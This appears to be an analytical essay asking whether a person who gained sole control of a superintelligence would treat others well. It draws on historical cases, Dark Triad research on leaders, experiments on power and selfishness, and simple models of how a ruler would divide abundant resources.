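The Belgian half of the comparison is less secure. Early in Leopold's reign, only about 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote, which makes it harder to attribute the country's good policies to broad support. Ministers and parliament also shaped the reforms, so Belgium's record doesn't show how much Leopold himself cared about Belgians.

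### Unneeded people and starving people

Cousin_it accepts that Leopold may be a poor analogy, because a ruler with AI would be under no economic pressure to exploit anyone. He then turns to Native Americans, whose labour the early United States largely did without. Their position had been stronger while Britain, France and the United States competed for their trade and military help. After the War of 1812, the nations east of the Mississippi could no longer count on a foreign ally. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and the government expelled the Cherokee, Creek and other south-eastern nations from land that settlers wanted, much of it for cotton. Thousands died. The Cherokee were expelled even though the Supreme Court had upheld their rights against Georgia in 1832.

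Herd answers that Americans wanted the land, just as Leopold wanted rubber. He is right about the motive, but cousin_it's example still shows that people nobody needs can be in great danger if they have something valuable. Replacing labour with machines doesn't remove that danger, because people would still occupy land and use energy. Duvenaud suggests that the resources needed to support humans might instead run millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic or morally superior. Cousin_it similarly fears that the ruler might create new creatures he likes better than us. Whether a ruler with whole galaxies available would let humanity keep the Earth depends on how little he would give up by being generous.

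Famine in India is harder for Herd to explain, because the British had little to gain from letting people starve. Cousin_it says that regular famines killed many millions under colonial rule and stopped immediately at independence. This somewhat overstates a real contrast, since major famines had already become rarer in the early twentieth century, after the colonial government adopted rules for famine relief. The last great famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, four years before independence.

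The economist Amartya Sen found that Bengal's food supply was not exceptionally low during the famine of 1943. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what many rural labourers could pay, and the government failed to respond in time. Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid famine because newspapers report hunger early and governments fear losing elections. Self-rule without those safeguards does not reliably prevent famine, as China's famine under Mao showed. Sen also stressed that elections had done much less to end everyday malnutrition in India, which attracts less attention than a famine.

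Sen's account supports cousin_it's view that accountability saves lives. It also weakens the idea that people suffer only when a ruler profits from their suffering, because neglect can kill millions. Sen thought that preventing a famine was usually cheap, since famines threaten only a small part of the population, and temporary paid work can let those people buy food. Colonial officials could often have afforded to do more, but they had other priorities, and relief competed with the war for money and transport. A superintelligence could remove that competition and organise relief without effort from the ruler, but he would still have to want it done.

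### What the ruler wants for its own sake

With a superintelligence, Leopold could have made rubber without Congolese workers. He might then have left the Congolese alone, or shown them the paternal benevolence that a hostile historian, quoted by Bueno de Mesquita, saw in his attitude to social questions in Belgium. He might also have driven them off land he wanted for something else. We can't infer from his record which he would have done, because he always stood to profit from mistreating people in the Congo and always had to work within institutions in Belgium.

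To predict how Leopold would have treated subjects he didn't need, we would have to start with what he wanted for its own sake, including whatever he wanted the rubber money for. Olson thought that autocrats' appetites for military power, international prestige and larger domains cost their subjects more than palaces did. A ruler could keep those appetites after he stopped needing anybody's labour or taxes, and he could still feel affection, religious conviction and hatred.

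## What kind of person gains control

People gain power by winning elections, promotions, boardroom disputes or coups, and any of these contests might select for people who care less than most about others. Psychologists study this possibility mainly through the "Dark Triad" of personality traits: narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (little remorse or concern for others, often with impulsiveness). Everyone has these traits to some degree, and most research on leaders concerns levels well short of a clinical diagnosis. Researchers have studied sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, much less.

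### Psychopathic traits among managers

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined data from 92 independent samples and found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Headlines have claimed that one chief executive in five is a psychopath, but Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence of psychopaths filling every executive suite. The link can look stronger in single studies, such as one of more than 300 white-collar workers in which Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin found substantially more psychopathy at the upper corporate levels (cited in Nai and Toros, 2020, *The peculiar personality of strongmen*).

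Though small, these effects count against the idea that organisations promote people purely for doing their jobs well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples and found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism went with poorer job performance. Narcissists are more likely to become leaders, apparently because they are extraverted, but according to *Narcissism and Leadership* they are no more effective than others. In research by Landay and colleagues, reported in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership positions people held, but not with their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. People with these traits may be better at getting posts than at winning their colleagues' respect.

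The link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader appeared in men but was largely absent in women. Landay and Harms conclude that organisations are failing to screen out such men.

Psychopathy scores are hard to interpret because they combine boldness, impulsiveness and meanness, and only meanness bears directly on how a ruler would treat people. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* reports that employees tended to rate managers they saw as bold as less abusive, and managers they saw as mean or impulsive as more abusive. The weak correlation between psychopathy and leadership could come entirely from boldness, in which case successful managers would be no meaner than anyone else. But if impulsiveness holds people's careers back, meanness could be more strongly linked to leadership than the correlation suggests.

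The measurements also have faults. Researchers judged leaders' effectiveness from ratings by supervisors, colleagues and subordinates, and from what the leaders said about themselves. Manipulative people may lie on a questionnaire. Employees who resent a manager may call him both heartless and incompetent, which would create a correlation between the two ratings even if he were neither.

### Autocrats as experts see them

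Heads of state rarely take personality tests, so Nai and Toros asked scholars of each country's politics to rate election candidates. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019, with an average of about six scholars per candidate. Fourteen of the candidates were right-wing leaders whom observers often call autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Rodrigo Duterte. For each dark trait, the scholars rated two statements, such as that the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive", on a scale from 0 to 4.

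The autocrats scored 3.05 for psychopathy, against 2.15 for the other candidates. They also scored higher for narcissism (3.39 against 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 against 2.18). Nai and Toros give the difference in psychopathy as 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula assumes two groups of equal size. With groups of 14 and 143, their test statistic of 4.20 implies a difference of

d = 4.20 × √(1/14 + 1/143) ≈ 1.2

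standard deviations, which is considerably larger.

The experts' politics may have affected these scores. On average they placed themselves slightly left of centre, and all fourteen autocrats were on the right. When Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy shrank from 0.90 points to 0.50 but remained statistically significant, so partisanship is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hostility toward foreign politicians is also an unlikely explanation, since 77% of the experts worked in the country whose candidates they rated.

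Circular reasoning is harder to rule out. Duterte made little secret of extrajudicial killings in his war on drugs. Anyone who knew this would probably call him callous, and such conduct is also why observers call him an autocrat. Nai and Toros didn't ask the experts who was an autocrat, but the experts knew how these leaders had behaved. They may have been describing that behaviour rather than a personality that came before it and caused it. In separate tests, undergraduates rated selected politicians much as the experts did, but both groups could have formed their opinions from the same news reports.

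All fourteen leaders came to power through elections, so we can learn little from the results about people who seize power by force. The other candidates were not especially humble either. Narcissism had the highest average score of all the traits across the whole sample, and Emmanuel Macron scored above 3.5 for it, as Putin and Silvio Berlusconi did. The University of Amsterdam (2020) mentions Angela Merkel and Jacinda Ardern as leaders with somewhat lower scores on the dark traits.

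### How elites divide money

Economists have tried to measure people's concern for others more directly, by having them divide real money. Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits did this in 2007, 2010 and 2013 with 208 students at Yale Law School, whose graduates often reach powerful positions. According to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015), each student divided money with an anonymous person, and the researchers varied how much the student had to give up for the other person to gain a dollar. Sometimes giving up one dollar gave the other person ten, according to ABA Journal's *Study of Yale law students helps explain economic inequality, authors say*.

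Varying the price separates two preferences. One is how much people value their own payment compared with someone else's, and the other is whether they care more about equality or about the total. If x is the student's payment and y the other person's, a standard way to represent both is

U = [αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ]^(1/p).

A fair-minded person gives both payments equal weight, so α = 0.5. For a completely selfish person, α = 1. A negative p means the person cares more about equality, and a positive p means they care more about the total amount (efficiency).

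Suppose a student has $60 and can give some of it to another person, who gains only $1 for every $2 the student gives up. A student who cared only about equality would give up $40, leaving both people with $20. If the other person instead gained $2 for every $1, that student would give up $20, leaving both with $40. A fair-minded student who cared only about the total would keep all $60 in the first case and give it all away in the second, so that the other person received $120. Most people are less extreme, but researchers can tell which way they lean from whether they give up more or less money as giving becomes more expensive.

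About 80% of the Yale students favoured efficiency over equality, compared with about 50% of a broad sample of Americans aged 40 or under, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. The students were also less likely to be fair-minded and more likely to be selfish. Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one, so party loyalty was a poor guide to how they would divide money. Students who favoured efficiency in the experiment were more likely to choose private-sector careers, while those who favoured equality more often chose non-profit work.

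The finding that elites are more selfish is less secure. Nax and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are elites really less fair-minded?* that the Yale students played interactive versions of the game while the general public played standard ones. When Nax and colleagues gave both groups the standard version, they found no significant class difference, and the elites were, if anything, less selfish.

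A newer experiment avoids the problem of selfishness by giving participants no stake in the result. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, asked 271 MBA students at Cornell to divide money between two workers, one of whom had won $6 while the other had nothing. The winner had either performed better at a task or won a coin flip. The researchers measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when both workers receive the same amount and 1 when one receives everything.

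When luck decided the winner, the MBA students left a Gini coefficient of 0.43, or about $4.30 for the winner and $1.70 for the loser. The combined figure from four representative American samples was 0.29, or about $3.90 and $2.10, but the students did not differ significantly from two of those samples. The difference was clearer when the loser gained only 50 cents for each dollar taken from the winner. The students' Gini coefficient then rose by 0.21, while it hardly changed in a representative sample.

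Evidence about richer people is mixed. Preuss and colleagues report that Cohn and others found the top 5% of Americans by income or wealth less averse to inequality than the general public. Yet this group left a Gini coefficient of 0.27 after a coin flip, well below the MBA students' figure. Business owners were more tolerant of inequality, at 0.35. Technology founders are more likely than law students to control a superintelligence, but much less is known about how they would divide money. Preuss and colleagues leave comparisons between the elites of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington to future research.

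A preference for efficiency is different from malevolence. A ruler who wanted the largest total benefit might produce a better future than one who insisted on equality however much that reduced the total, at least on views that value total wellbeing. Selfishness is more worrying, but we can't infer how a person would divide the resources of a galaxy from how they split a few dollars in a game.

### How extreme selection magnifies a weak correlation

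Most managers reach their positions after competing with dozens or hundreds of people. The ruler of the world would have come out ahead of millions. When selection is this extreme, even a weak correlation between a trait and gaining power can make the ruler very different from the average person in that trait.

Suppose that a harmful trait and success at gaining power both follow bell curves in the population, with a correlation of r between them. The most successful person in a million is about five standard deviations above average in success. On average, that person is then 5r standard deviations above average in the trait, with a remaining spread of √(1 − r²). Since the worst 1% of the population lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, the chance that the selected person belongs to it is

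P = 1 − Φ((2.33 − 5r) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. With no correlation, the chance is 1%. At r = 0.1 it is about 3%, at r = 0.2 about 9%, and at r = 0.3 about 19%. Researchers usually call a correlation of 0.1 small and one of 0.3 moderate, so the difference between a small effect and a moderate one matters a great deal at the top.

The chance also depends on how many people the person is selected from. If that number were only a thousand, a correlation of 0.3 would give a chance of about 8%.

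These figures depend on the relationship staying equally strong at the extremes, which there is some reason to doubt. Landay and colleagues found small curved relationships between psychopathic traits and leadership. Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level may help leaders act boldly while a high level makes them reckless. If extreme psychopathy harms a career, the calculation overstates the danger. But imperfect questionnaires usually make correlations look weaker than they are, so the true r could be higher than measured.

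The calculation also requires a correlation that nobody has measured for people who gain control of a country, let alone a superintelligence. The evidence on managers suggests it is nearer 0.1 than 0.3, but that evidence concerns psychopathy as a whole and mostly much lower positions. Nai and Toros's study doesn't provide the correlation because it compared politicians with one another, not with the population they came from.

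### Competence or ruthlessness

Habryka accepts that power and bad character are correlated, but argues in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that people who gain power must be selected mostly for competence. An autocrat has to outmanoeuvre able rivals, which someone with a badly disordered mind is unlikely to manage. He also thinks that much of what looks like evil in such leaders comes from what they must do to keep power. In a reply to a commenter, he guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil.

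This fits his claim about competence. Picking one person out of a million means halving the field about twenty times, while picking one out of ten means halving it a little more than three times. Most of the selection could therefore be for ability or luck, even if the winner were worse than nine people in ten.

Even if the guess is right and Putin is typical of people selected as one in a million, the worst 1% of people would be about fourteen times as common among such winners as in the population. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above average, so 5r would equal 1.28 and r would be about 0.26. Character would then explain only about 7% of the variation in success, and ability and luck could explain the rest, but a winner would still have about a 14% chance of being among the worst 1%.

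One commenter replies that the people who reach the top are selected above all for callousness. A plausible mechanism is that people on the way up repeatedly have to choose between harming someone and losing an opportunity, and those unwilling to do harm sometimes lose out. Even if callousness gives only a small advantage each time, the advantages can add up.

Suppose that gaining power requires winning twenty contests in a row, and that an ordinary competitor has an even chance in each. About one in a million will succeed. If 1% of competitors are exceptionally callous and this raises their chance in each contest to 55%, they will make up about 6% of the winners. At 60%, they will make up about 28%. These shares are somewhat too high, because callous competitors would increasingly face one another in later rounds.

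Callousness could also be a disadvantage. People need allies to rise, and a reputation for betrayal makes allies harder to find. If callousness reduced a competitor's chance of winning each contest to 45%, callous people would make up only about 0.1% of the winners. The evidence on managers suggests that callousness gives a small advantage, at least to men, but laws, personnel departments and concern for the company's reputation restrain callous behavior in companies. Callousness may help more in a struggle for control of an army or a state.

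A person who seizes narrow control must also have been willing to do so, and many people with the opportunity might decline. If a tenth of those with the opportunity were callous, and they were three times as likely as the others to take it, a quarter of the people who seized control would be callous. This selection effect would not apply to someone who received control lawfully, and it would apply less to someone who seized it because they feared that a worse person would otherwise succeed.

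### Willingness to hurt people and enjoyment of it

Contests for control reward people who are willing to hurt others for gain, but not necessarily people who enjoy it. An official who ruins a rival to win promotion has a reason to stop once the rival is out of the way. One who enjoys ruining people may continue and make enemies who can later damage his career. Enjoying it might help someone compete by removing their reluctance, but it could also lead them to waste time and lose allies.

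But people who enjoy having power over others have an additional reason to seek it, so more of them may compete for it. One of Habryka's commenters describes acquaintances who won scholarships after interviews that looked for leadership potential, and who "absolutely relish crushing others' wills". This is only an anecdote, but selection committees could easily mistake enjoyment of dominating others for leadership potential.

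Habryka puts Putin at the 90th percentile for evil in general, but gives only about a 3% chance that Putin has an active preference for torture. Habryka thinks such preferences are extremely rare, even among powerful people in authoritarian states, and that reports of them usually come from propaganda. Other commenters suspect that many people enjoy terrorising others, or want there to be some group they are allowed to treat cruelly.

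Whether a ruler enjoys hurting people matters more once he no longer needs to exploit or frighten anyone, because enjoyment would still give him a reason to do it. The Dark Triad has no separate measure of sadism, so we can't tell from Nai and Toros's ratings which of their fourteen autocrats, if any, enjoy hurting people.

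## What holding power does to a person

Whoever gained control of a superintelligence might keep it for decades or longer, and the experience could change them. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Other people think power mostly reveals or amplifies the character a person already had, because the powerful have less need to restrain themselves. Herd thinks that secure power would gradually make most people better.

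These hypotheses predict different results when a kind person and a callous one are given the same power. If power corrupts, both become worse. If it amplifies character, the kind person does more good and the callous person does more harm. If secure power improves people, the kind person becomes kinder and the callous one may too, though Herd makes an exception for the very worst people. If Acton was right that power corrupts, choosing a decent ruler would give only temporary protection. If power amplifies character, the choice of ruler would matter more than almost anything else.

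### How power loosens restraint

In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed an influential explanation of how power affects people. Powerful people have more money, comfort and praise than others, and fewer people interfere with them. They therefore notice opportunities for reward, feel good, judge quickly and act on impulse, a pattern the psychologists called "approach". People without power face more threats and punishments, so they watch for danger, think carefully before acting and pay attention to what others want, a pattern called "inhibition". The theory predicts that powerful people will more often behave inappropriately and treat others as a means to their own ends.

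This partly supports Acton, but it also fits amplification, since a person who acts freely on impulse will act on generous impulses too. The psychologists expected power to make people behave more consistently, because they would adapt less to whoever was watching.

They also expected the effects to depend on how stable the power was and whether its holder was accountable to anyone. A manager who could lose her job or has to explain her decisions has reason to remain careful. On this theory, some kinds of threat keep powerful people attentive to others, which is a difficulty for Herd's view that threats make rulers worse.

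### Leaders dividing real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested Acton's claim by giving students power over other people's pay. In the first of two experiments, they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision affecting followers in the same room.

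In the simplest version, a leader had one follower and three options. By default, the leader received 220 points and the follower 190, which the researchers later converted into money. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180 in total. Some had three followers, who divided the losses between them. Leaders with more followers or more options chose selfishly more often:

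| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. In the final sample, 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three blocks of five. Each leader began with one follower and three options. The researchers gave 72 of the leaders two more followers in the second block and the very selfish option in the third.

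As these 72 leaders gained power, the estimated probability that they would choose selfishly all five times in a block rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Among the other leaders, the probability stayed between 13% and 15%. Many leaders also broke their own stated rule. Among those who had said that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly, 47% of the low-power group and 19% of the high-power group never chose selfishly in the last two blocks.

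People who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire were less selfish at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. The effect was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. The testosterone result comes from a single sample and needs more confirmation than the main finding.

### Temptation or a change of character

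Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Let x be how much a leader takes, l the leader's gain from each unit taken, and n the most that other people consider acceptable. The leader's satisfaction is

U = L + lx − θ(p) × max(x − n, 0),

where L is the leader's starting pay and θ is the discomfort of each unit taken beyond the acceptable amount. A leader will break the rule if l is greater than θ. The researchers assume that θ falls as power, p, increases, so a powerful person feels less discomfort about the same act.

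But leaders might also have taken more without feeling any differently about breaking the rule. A leader who dislikes breaking it as much as losing 100 points will refuse a selfish option worth 50 points but accept one worth 150. Extra followers may have made selfishness easier in another way. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20 instead of the 60 a single follower would have lost, so the leader did less harm to any one person. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty.

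The experiments are therefore good evidence that people take more when they have more power over others, but weaker evidence that power damages their character. To show lasting damage, the researchers would have had to remove the extra power and see whether the leaders still took more than they did before they had it. But temptation alone could harm a ruler's subjects, since nobody would ever take the ruler's power away. A ruler could also spread a small loss over billions of people and feel little guilt about any of them.

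There is some evidence that power changes how leaders think. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) also paid leaders according to their decisions, and separately varied the number of followers and the number of options. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning. Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed that narcissism links power to corruption, and found that power increased the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism in people with high testosterone.

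### Evidence that power reveals character

Moral identity is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more self-interested and people with a strong one less so. The paper traced this to awareness of the moral side of a decision, which power increased in people with a strong moral identity and reduced in people with a weak one.

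This is almost exactly what amplification predicts, but hard to reconcile with the Swiss result that honesty did not protect leaders. The two studies measured different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, while the Swiss leaders actually controlled someone's pay. It may be easier to live up to one's ideals while feeling powerful than when a selfish choice pays well. The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) concludes that power often produces a sense of entitlement, but that its effects are not always bad and may depend on the individual.

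The effects of power also depend on whether other people respect the person who holds it. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) gave some participants power over a partner and separately varied the status of their role. When participants chose activities for their partners, those with power but low status chose the most demeaning ones, such as barking like a dog. The researchers reasoned that low status feels threatening and that power frees people to act on that feeling. Halevy told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) that people in such positions behave badly because of the position, not because they are unpleasant people.

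If this applies to rulers, how someone gains control could affect how they treat people afterwards. A ruler who took over by force might command everyone while knowing that most of them despised him. An elected leader who gained control lawfully would be less likely to start out despised.

### Findings that failed to replicate

In many studies of power, researchers ask people to remember or imagine having it, then measure how they think or behave. Bendahan and colleagues criticise this method because participants may guess what the researchers want, and because imagining power is different from having it. Other researchers have also failed to reproduce several well-known findings about power and rank.

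In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that two minutes in an expansive posture raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people, about five times as many as in the original study. Their participants felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and willingness to take risks did not change. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real.

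A more relevant failed replication concerns the finding that power makes people worse at seeing others' points of view. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported this effect in 2006, and researchers have often used it to explain why powerful people harm others. Many Labs 3, which repeated ten psychological findings with some 3,000 people, found no such effect in 2016. Researchers have also failed to reproduce a finding that drivers of expensive cars are more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians.

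The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the most famous supposed proof that power corrupts, is better evidence about obedience to researchers than about power. Students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but Thibault Le Texier showed from the experiment's archives in 2019 that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners.

These failures cast more doubt on the explanations of why power might corrupt than on the Swiss results, which came from giving people real control over real money. But the Swiss results come from only two experiments at one business school, which is limited evidence for a general law.

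### Herd's case for secure power

Many past rulers risked death or torture if they lost power, and their families often shared the risk. Herd thinks this fear, and the rivalry that caused it, made most rulers worse than they would otherwise have been. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have little reason for fear or rivalry. Since Herd believes circumstances largely shape people's conduct and eventually their character, he expects such a ruler first to behave better and then, over decades, to become a better person.

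The first part of this argument is sound. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered. The risk was about 1% for each year of a reign, or about 18% over twenty years.

The claim that fear made rulers worse is only partly right, because rulers fear different things. Fear of assassination can lead a ruler to kill people he suspects, but fear of losing an election can lead him to build roads for people who didn't vote for him, as happened in Kenya. A superintelligence would remove both fears. Herd's argument holds only if the first does more harm than the second does good, which is more plausible for a ruler with decent values than for one who behaved well only because he had to.

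The new ruler would also have just come through a struggle for control. Herd accepts that such struggles favour bad people and make them worse, so security would have to undo that damage before it could improve anyone. A ruler may still feel threatened after the danger has passed. Someone who seized control because he distrusted everybody else might distrust his own AI, or fear that his closest colleagues were waiting to take control from him.

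Herd says that secure power "purifies", meaning that it would make a ruler's beliefs and values more coherent. He expects this to be very good if the values are good on balance and very bad if they are not. His theory therefore resembles the view that power amplifies the values a person already has. He is optimistic because he believes most people have more goodwill than ill will.

### Whether safer rulers behaved better

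The Roman emperor Augustus is an example that supports Herd's view. In 43 BC, while fighting for control of Rome, he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. After he defeated his last major rival, he ruled for more than forty years and pardoned many opponents. The philosopher Seneca refused to call this mercy, because he thought Augustus had only grown tired of cruelty. Augustus also still needed the cooperation of senators and soldiers, so he may have been mild for political reasons.

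Mao treated honest criticism as an attack even when he was physically safe. He faced no serious armed rival when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy the following year, Mao dismissed him, and the campaign intensified while millions were starving.

People with absolute power over a small domain provide another test. Russian landowners before 1861 had great power over their serfs and, in most years, little to fear from them. Herd argues that the landowners were usually selfish rather than sadistic, and that some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing financial ruin. But he says everything he knows about the period comes from questioning AI models. Even if he is right, personal safety did not make the landowners generous, since freeing their serfs would have cost them a great deal.

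None of these cases isolates the effect of security on how rulers behave. Many of history's safest monarchs were safe partly because laws and parliaments limited their power, which gave opponents less reason to kill them. Their good behaviour could have come from the limits rather than the safety. No past ruler was secure, unconstrained and able to be generous while giving up almost nothing, so history can't confirm or refute Herd's prediction.

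### Comfort and the need for approval

A commenter on the 2026 debate objects that extreme comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally because necessity, unhappiness or an unexpected event forces them to, and a ruler could avoid all three. The commenter imagines a three-year-old with unlimited power who gets everything they ask for and never faces a challenge or matures intellectually unless they ask to. The child would probably not grow into a good person, and an adult with unlimited power might be in a similar position.

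Research on personality gives this objection some support. In 2006, Brent Roberts and colleagues combined data from 92 long-term samples and found that people generally became more conscientious and emotionally stable between the ages of 20 and 40. Roberts and others have argued that much of this change comes from meeting the demands of jobs, partners and children. A ruler could ignore all these demands, and so might not improve with age as most people do.

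Herd's reply would be that a ruler has centuries in which to become curious or bored and ask for something better. The commenter represents this idea as a small constant probability, ε, that the ruler makes the right request on any given day. If ε is one in 10,000, the probability that it happens within a century is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

But the ruler could first make a request that prevents improvement, such as asking the AI to remove his doubts. If the daily probability of the good request is ε, that of the request that prevents improvement is δ, and both are small, the chance that the good request comes first is about ε / (ε + δ). However long the ruler lives, this chance is above 50% only if ε is larger than δ. When δ is three times as large as ε, the chance is only 25%.

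Herd answered the commenter with a simpler claim that doesn't require anyone's values to change. If a ruler cares even slightly more about people's wellbeing than about making them suffer, he only has to tell his AI to make their lives better. This answers the complacency objection but gives up the claim that power improves people, so the result would depend on the values the ruler already had.

Another commenter points out that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might try to control culture so that people kept admiring him. Herd accepts this is a real concern, but considers it much milder than the fear that enemies will torture one's family. He also thinks the easiest way to become popular would be to give people good lives. That is probably true for a ruler who wants sincere approval, but Mao's response to Peng suggests that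 a ruler might prefer to silence his critics.

### From small stakes to absolute power

The Swiss leaders in the second experiment were about 21 years old, held power for one session, had at most three followers and earned about $59 on average. We can't extrapolate from the difference between one follower and three to how someone with eight billion subjects would behave. Leaders in the experiments could also get extra money only if their followers lost more than the leaders gained, while a ruler with a superintelligence could often become richer without taking anything from anyone.

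In some ways, leaders in the experiments were closer to having absolute power than ordinary politicians are. Their followers could not resist, punish the leader or find out who had made the decision. Most leaders in that position broke a rule they had endorsed shortly before, for a fairly small reward. A candidate's sincere promise to use a superintelligence responsibly is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with it.

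The laboratory evidence is about the first hours of power, and Herd's argument is about its effects after decades, so both could be right. A ruler might behave selfishly at first and become more generous after many years of safety. The outcome would then depend heavily on whether he could still undo his early decisions.

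## Whether abundance would make rulers generous

Unlike the leaders in the Swiss experiments, a ruler with a superintelligence would rarely have to give up anything he wanted in order to treat other people well. One person can use only so much food, space and comfort, and the resources left over would be enormous. A ruler with even slight goodwill could make everyone else rich and hardly notice the loss. This is the main reason to think a fairly selfish person might still produce a good future.

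### The argument from abundance

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) call a value resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. Ending hunger is an example, because more food doesn't help once everyone has enough to eat. They argue that in a large enough economy, a small fraction of output could satisfy many such values at once.

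The 2018 version of the paper describes a hypothetical economy that could give every human $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare, using 5% of its output. This would require world output to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the paper cites, has argued that output could double every year or even every month after machines reach human-level intelligence.

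In such an economy, whether the owner gives anything matters more than how much. A poor state that spends 0.1% of its income on foreigners does little for them, but a sufficiently rich state could give everybody in the world an excellent life for the same share, and raising it to 10% might add little. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for very small quantities. They conclude that in a very rich world, the most important thing is to minimise the chance that there is no altruism at all.

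The argument that abundance would make rulers generous applies only to values that few people oppose except because of their cost. With abundance, a ruler could afford temples for every religion, but a ruler who hated one of those religions would be no more willing to allow it.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people thinking about superhuman AI have traditionally expected a takeover by humans to go better than one by AI, partly because a human, however selfish, would eventually have to use the rest of the universe for something. Davidson thinks the question is more complicated. Carl Shulman, who researches the economic and political effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that humanity would probably reach a society where everyone could be prosperous and fairly happy. His reasons included pluralism as well as goodwill, so his forecast doesn't apply to a single ruler.

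Herd applies the argument to a single ruler, asking "how many galaxies can one person enjoy alone?" He points out that most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing.

### Three ways to divide the same resources

Suppose a ruler has R units of resources. He keeps c for his own use and gives x to everyone else, so c + x = R. The number a represents his goodwill. How much he gives depends on a and on whether his desires weaken as he satisfies them.

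One possibility is that his satisfaction is

U = ln(c) + a·x.

The natural logarithm, ln, grows ever more slowly, so his tenth palace adds much less than his first. If he already keeps c units, keeping another is worth 1/c to him, while giving it away is always worth a. He therefore stops adding to his own share when c = 1/a. If a = 0.01, he keeps 100 units and gives away the rest.

If there were only 100 units in total, this man would keep them all and look completely selfish, but if there were a million, he would give away 99.99% without having become any kinder. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar planner, who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. She allows factory farming while the economy is small and discourages it once the economy is large enough. If she did not care about animals at all, no amount of growth would change her policy.

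But the ruler's concern for others may also weaken as they become richer. His satisfaction is then

U = ln(c) + a·ln(x).

An extra unit is now worth 1/c to him if he keeps it and a/x if he gives it away. He gives until these are equal, at x = aR/(1 + a), so other people receive a share of a/(1 + a) however rich he becomes. When a = 0.01, that share is about 1%.

Finally, suppose that neither desire ever weakens:

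U = b·c + a·x.

If each unit of resources is always worth b to a ruler when he keeps it and a when he gives it away, he will put everything to whichever use he values more. If b = 1 and a = 0.01, he gives other people nothing, even if he owns every galaxy. A ruler might value resources this way if he wanted as many monuments, or as many copies of himself, as the universe could hold.

With a million units to divide and b = 1, other people would receive these shares:

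| Ruler's satisfaction | a = 0.001 | a = 0.01 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(c) + a·x | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| ln(c) + a·ln(x) | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| b·c + a·x | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Making the ruler a hundred times kinder changes the top row by about a tenth of a percentage point and doesn't change the bottom row. As long as he has some goodwill, the shape of his desires matters much more than how much goodwill he has.

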